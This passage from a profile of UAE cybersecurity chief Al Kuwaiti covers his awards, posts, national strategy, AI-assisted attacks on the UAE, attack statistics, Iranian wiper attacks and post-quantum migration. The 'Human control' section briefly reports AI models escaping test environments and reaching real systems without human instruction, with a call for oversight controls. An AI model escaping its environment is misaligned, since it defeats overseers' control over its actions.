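| World Summit on the Information Society champion award | World Summit on the Information Society Forum | 2026 | Announced as Al Kuwaiti's | The Council's StaySafe Nation program |

The World Economic Forum gives no year for the (ISC)² award and says only in general terms that he received it for his work to improve cybersecurity and build up the field in the UAE.

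Al Kuwaiti personally received the Global Leadership Award at GISEC in March 2023. It came from the Cybersecurity Excellence Awards, an annual competition run by Cybersecurity Insiders, whose founder also runs a large LinkedIn group for security professionals. The Council hosts GISEC, so he accepted the award at his own organization's event. Competition was probably light. EC-MEA reports more than 800 entries in 300 categories that year, an average of fewer than three per category, though the leadership category may have drawn more.

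Cyber Pulse won its award in Geneva the same week, and the prize went to the campaign, not to Al Kuwaiti. The World Summit on the Information Society was a United Nations summit on digital development, held in two stages in 2003 and 2005, and an annual forum in Geneva follows up on its goals.

The state news agency's report in Emarat Al Youm, a Dubai newspaper, says Al Kuwaiti won the champion award at the forum in July 2026. It also says the award recognized StaySafe Nation, the Council's program to raise cybersecurity awareness across society, so it is most accurate to say that he accepted the program's award as head of the Council. ITU, which gave Cyber Pulse its prize in 2023, also publishes the GCI and helped run the Council's 2025 drill, so a good part of the international recognition for his work comes from a single UN agency.

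## Current posts and statements on AI and cyber threats, 2025 to 2026

### The posts he holds

Al Kuwaiti was still Head of Cyber Security and chairman of the Council on 7 December 2026, when he spoke at the Gitex technology fair in Dubai. Gokulan gives both titles in *Beyond AI cyberattacks*, a Gulf News report from that day.

The evidence for his other posts is older. They come from the World Economic Forum's profile, which has no date and mentions no year later than 2022, so he may have left some of them since:

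- managing director of the National Data Center
- board member of the UAE Council for Digital Wellbeing
- board member of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority
- board member of the Federal Geographic Information Center
- adviser to the College of Information Technology at United Arab Emirates University
- adviser to the Emirates ICT Innovation Center at Khalifa University
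- adjunct professor in homeland security at Rabdan Academy
- visiting lecturer at Khalifa University and the National Defense College

### The 2025 strategy and the 2026 priorities

The National Cybersecurity Strategy that the Cabinet approved in February 2025 has five pillars, each with one aim, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet approves National Cybersecurity Strategy, API-First Policy*. The announcement gives no duration for the strategy, but Al Kuwaiti said at a media forum in Ajman in November 2026 that it rested on five priorities for the next five years. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan listed these priorities on 18 November, and they do not quite match the pillars.

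| Pillar, February 2025 | Aim | Closest priority, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A coherent, effective system for governing cybersecurity | Governance and legislation |
| Protection | A secure and resilient digital environment | None |
| Innovation | Safe and fast adoption of new technology | Readiness for emerging technology |
| Establishing and building | Stronger national capabilities in digitization and cybersecurity | Investment in people |
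| Partnership | Cooperation at home and abroad | Partnerships |
| None | None | Sovereign technology |

The main addition in 2026 is sovereign technology, systems the country can control without depending entirely on foreign companies. Protection no longer has its own heading, though the other priorities presumably support it. The wording on innovation is also more cautious, with the aim changing from adopting new technology quickly and safely in 2025 to being ready for it in 2026.

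The strategy itself has probably not changed, and the November list is best read as his current emphasis. On 7 December, less than three weeks after the Ajman report, Al Kuwaiti named the original five pillars again, according to a state news agency report in Al Bayan. He had given yet another version in September, with policy as a separate item, Iqbal reports in *UAE's first line of cyber defence is 'the community,' says Al Kuwaiti*.

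The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 helps explain that emphasis. In remarks published by Al Bayan on 14 November, Al Kuwaiti said recent events had shown the value of data centers inside the country. He said a "national cloud" had hosted many systems, made up for some services that failed, and kept banks, hospitals and government offices working. He still wanted foreign partners, as long as they did not limit the country's ability to make its own decisions.

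The UAE has used both local development and foreign partners. Rasheed's *UAE faces over 800,000 cyberattacks daily* describes a "Cyber Factory" that the Council opened with the company CPX Holding in May 2026 to develop defenses locally. The same year, the Council announced a cybersecurity center in Abu Dhabi with the American company Dell.

### How attackers use AI

Al Kuwaiti warned in April 2025 that AI made cybercrime easier to commit. In an interview in Washington, he described a sharp rise in very realistic phishing messages and deepfakes, which are fabricated but lifelike images, video or sound. Combs reports in *UAE can become exporter of cyber security talent, senior official says* that Al Kuwaiti cited a 2025 report on the state of cybersecurity in the UAE.

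During the war he described more technical uses, saying that hackers wrote malicious code and looked for weaknesses in the UAE's infrastructure with ChatGPT and WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Deploys ChatGPT in Growing Cyber Offensive Against UAE, Says Official*. In November 2026 he said attackers had also used AI to find previously unknown software flaws. These are more useful to attackers than flaws the software maker has already fixed, because defenders don't yet have a patch for them.

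He also said that attackers had tried to get into institutions with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Some of the agents had fabricated digital identities, which made the attacks harder to trace. Ali reports in *UAE uncovers 40 terrorist groups as hackers target homes and critical infrastructure* that he said AI had become "the attacker, the adviser, the operator and the designer". He did not name an institution or describe a particular case.

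The Council gave more specific examples in a presentation at Gitex in December. One was a spying campaign against about 30 organizations in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical tasks. The Council also cited a report from 11 May 2026 on signs that attackers had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. These cases make Al Kuwaiti's warnings credible, but in its account Al Bayan does not connect either to the UAE.

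### How defenders should use it

Al Kuwaiti told a conference in Washington on 10 September 2025 that he expected AI to help defenders more than criminals in five years' time (Combs, 2025, *AI will help cybersecurity experts more than criminals, senior UAE official says*). He hoped mainly for early warning systems that detect attacks before they happen.

He has not explained in detail why he expects defenders to come out ahead. They have some advantages, such as being able to inspect their own software and watch their own networks around the clock. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and a defender who finds it first still has to repair every affected system. His forecast runs to 2030, so the surge in attacks he reported in 2026 does not refute it.

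In November 2026 he said the Council was using AI to detect threats early, neutralize them, respond to attacks and deter attackers. According to Al Bayan, all sectors were connected to a national cybersecurity center that helped locate attacks and analyze their patterns. The Council had launched two AI tools that September. One helps specialists examine computer code and investigate incidents, and the other, called V7, distinguishes malicious files from legitimate ones. Rasheed describes the tools' purposes but gives no test results.

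AI is also part of his answer to a shortage of specialists. In April 2025 he planned to use AI agents to automate a wide range of tasks and to give the remaining staff better tools. The Council now has to supervise its own AI agents as well as stop hostile ones.

### People first, technology second

Al Kuwaiti regularly calls the public the first line of defense, and in November 2026 he ranked technology second. Iqbal reports him as saying that more than 85% of cyber threats begin with a user's mistaken or unintended click. The Council runs awareness campaigns and school lessons for this reason.

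The argument is good when applied to phishing, which he still ranked as the most common threat in August 2026, but weaker for the attacks he considers most dangerous. An intruder who exploits an unknown flaw in a water plant's control system may not need anyone to click on anything, in which case the plant depends on its engineers, backups and monitoring.

He also wants the public to resist false information. In September 2026 he told the Arab Media Summit that a country can recover from paralyzed systems, but that "cyberterrorism" also influences people's loyalties and values. He proposed strengthening national loyalty and traditional values in response. This goes well beyond the usual meaning of cybersecurity. It also raises the question of who decides which ideas are misleading, which Emarat Al Youm's report of the speech does not answer.

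### Human control and the risks he leaves out

His clearest statement about human control over AI came at the same summit, where he said that AI could help answer rumors but that people had to stay involved to make the answers reliable and credible. In December he described the UAE as a model for using AI within rules on governance, security, privacy and data protection. He wanted those rules to be flexible enough to allow innovation and companies to help develop them.

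The Council's Gitex presentation also covered AI models that had left their test environments and reached real systems without direct human instruction. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed such incidents. The Council called for clear controls and effective oversight, and said that every AI agent should have a known identity, defined permissions and a human responsible for what it does. These requirements are sensible, but they are harder to impose on attackers' agents than on a ministry's own.

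Al Kuwaiti's own remarks are mostly about the misuse of AI for malware, phishing, deepfakes, disinformation and attacks that are hard to trace. In press reports of his 2025 and 2026 speeches and interviews, he does not discuss AI systems that pursue their own goals, the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or the risk of excessive government surveillance using AI. When he discusses AI's effect on jobs, he mainly describes AI as a way to make up for a shortage of specialists. Most of these subjects are outside his office's remit, but loss of control over AI agents is within it, because an agent breaking into a real system is a cybersecurity incident whatever its developer intended.

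### How many attacks?

In December 2020 Al Kuwaiti gave a percentage rise in attacks but no total. He and the Council have since given these figures:

- February 2025: 50,000 a day, reported by Virgin Radio Dubai during the arms fair IDEX
- April 2026: about 600,000, up from about 200,000 before the war, in Khaleej Times' *Iran ‘weaponises ChatGPT’ as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000*
- May 2026: more than 800,000 a day in recent months, a Council figure that Rasheed repeats
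- August 2026: 600,000 a day, in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتعامل مع 416 هجمة سيبرانية كل ثانية* (2026)
- September 2026: a daily average of 600,000 to 800,000 since 28 February, in an interview with the radio station Dubai Eye 103.8
- 15 September 2026: more than 640,000 stopped in one day, according to Emarat Al Youm
- October 2026: about 750,000 attempts over an unclear period, in a report by Syria's state news agency, Abdulhameed (2026), in *UAE thwarts 750,000 cyberattack attempts targeting vital sectors*

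Two more reports apparently date from the first months of the war. One puts the number of cyberattacks at over 500,000 a day. *UAE faces up to 700,000 cyberattacks a day amid regional tensions*, in Ata, puts it at up to 700,000.

Reporters have misstated some of these numbers. Al Bayan correctly converted 600,000 attacks a day to 25,000 an hour, but then gave 416 a second. The correct figure is 416 a minute, or about seven a second. Ata's *600,000 attacks a day*, in Gulf News, repeated the mistake in English. In September, Iqbal wrote that the UAE had faced 800,000 attacks during the whole crisis, but her article links to an earlier one that gives 800,000 as a daily figure.

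#### What the totals count

The totals may not all count the same thing, because neither Al Kuwaiti nor the Council has given a definition with them. He told Dubai Eye 103.8 that the average covered everything from minor attacks to wipers, which are malware built to destroy data. Khaleej Times' list for the 600,000 includes ransomware, attempts to overload websites, and data leaks, which are the result of an attack rather than an attempted one. It is also unclear whether a phishing message sent to 10,000 people counts as one attack or 10,000.

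The rise from 50,000 to 200,000 came before the war. Attacks may have quadrupled in a year, but the Council may also have connected more networks to its monitoring or started counting smaller events. The tripling after 28 February is easier to believe, since he compared the periods just before and after the war began, and one would expect a wartime surge. The later totals, between 600,000 and 800,000, are too loosely defined to show whether attacks rose or fell over the summer.

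He told Al Bayan in August that the UAE stopped all of these attacks without residents noticing. Khalil (2026), in *مخترق يتصل برئيس "الأمن السيبراني" ويطلب 5 ملايين دولار*, reports that a month later Al Kuwaiti described one in which an intruder broke into a private company that supports a government sector, reached its systems and data, and demanded $5 million. Al Kuwaiti said the defenders contained the attack and protected the data. "Stopped" therefore seems to include attacks in which the intruder got in but did not achieve his aim.

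There is little outside evidence on the totals. The Council announced in early 2026 that it had foiled "terrorist" attacks on the country's digital infrastructure, but it did not respond to questions from The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

### Wipers and Iran

Al Kuwaiti's warnings about wipers became more specific in November 2026. In the remarks published on 14 November, he said the world had already seen wipers and warned that attackers were now targeting operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in power stations, water networks, desalination plants and cooling systems. On 18 November, he told the World Police Summit in Dubai that Iran had used wipers against the UAE during the conflict to erase systems and cause as much disruption as possible, according to *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict* (Al Shouk, 2026).

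The next day Ali reported that the targets were electricity and water networks, desalination plants, schools and health care. Al Kuwaiti said that the defenders had stopped these attempts and that the attackers had then turned to individuals. They tried to break into cameras in homes, farms and cars, posted some of the footage online to spread alarm, and sent travelers fake messages about their flights.

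A wiper can do more lasting harm than ransomware because there may be no decryption key to buy. The victim has to restore the data from backups, if the attacker has not also reached them. If a desalination plant lost its control systems, the supply of drinking water could also be interrupted.

He also said the UAE had traced more than 40 terrorist organizations in a network across more than 20 countries. In Ali's report, he does not name the organizations or countries, or say how many of them have links to Iran.

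Al Kuwaiti has become more direct about Iran than he was in most reports of his 2020 interview. In September 2026 he called Iran a "main player" and attributed many attacks to its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces, according to The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026). But he did not tell Dubai Eye 103.8 how many attacks Iran had carried out.

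Al Kuwaiti says the attacks could continue while Iran's own internet was disrupted because the Revolutionary Guards worked through affiliates and had spent years building systems that could run on their own. This is technically plausible, since a computer in another country can carry on an attack without a connection to Tehran.

Microsoft's 2025 digital defense report provides some outside support for the attribution. It listed the UAE, Israel, the United States and India among the countries that Iran targeted most often, according to The National (2026). That makes Iranian involvement likely in general, but it cannot confirm who was behind a particular wiper or the 40 groups.

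On 8 September 2026, Al Bayan reported Al Kuwaiti as saying that AI made it hard, in some attacks, to tell whether a state, an organization or an individual was responsible. Investigators may well have solved the cases he described in November. But outsiders would need technical evidence, such as malware samples or server details, to check his conclusions, and the reports of his speeches contain none.

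### Post-quantum cryptography

Al Kuwaiti said at Gitex that by 7 December 2026, more than 15% of the UAE's critical infrastructure organizations had begun to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that would take ordinary computers impractically long to solve, but a powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them quickly.

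No such computer exists yet, but attackers can copy encrypted data now and keep it until they can read it. A hospital record or a diplomatic message may still be sensitive in 20 years, so changing the encryption after the first such computer appears would not protect data already stolen.

The Council says the UAE began preparing for post-quantum encryption in 2021, when developers started work on the country's first library of post-quantum algorithms. An encryption law followed in 2023 and a National Encryption Policy in November 2025. Gokulan reports that the policy requires government bodies to draw up formal plans for the transition.

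The national framework has two tracks, according to Al Bayan. Defense, law enforcement, government bodies and the central and national banks must use approved, nationally controlled encryption products and keep their data inside the country. Private companies in fields such as finance, telecommunications and health care can move in stages based on their risks, replacing selected parts of their encryption first. Like his November priorities, the stricter track emphasizes sovereignty.

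The state news agency also links the international rush to AI's growing ability to solve hard mathematical problems, which could threaten conventional encryption even without a quantum computer. Post-quantum algorithms may not prevent this, because they also depend on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but have not proved to be hard.

The 15% figure refers to organizations that have started building the new algorithms into their devices and software. Al Kuwaiti did not say how much of their data the algorithms already protect, how many organizations the percentage covers or when the rest must follow. He said the pace was increasing and promised further announcements during the fair.
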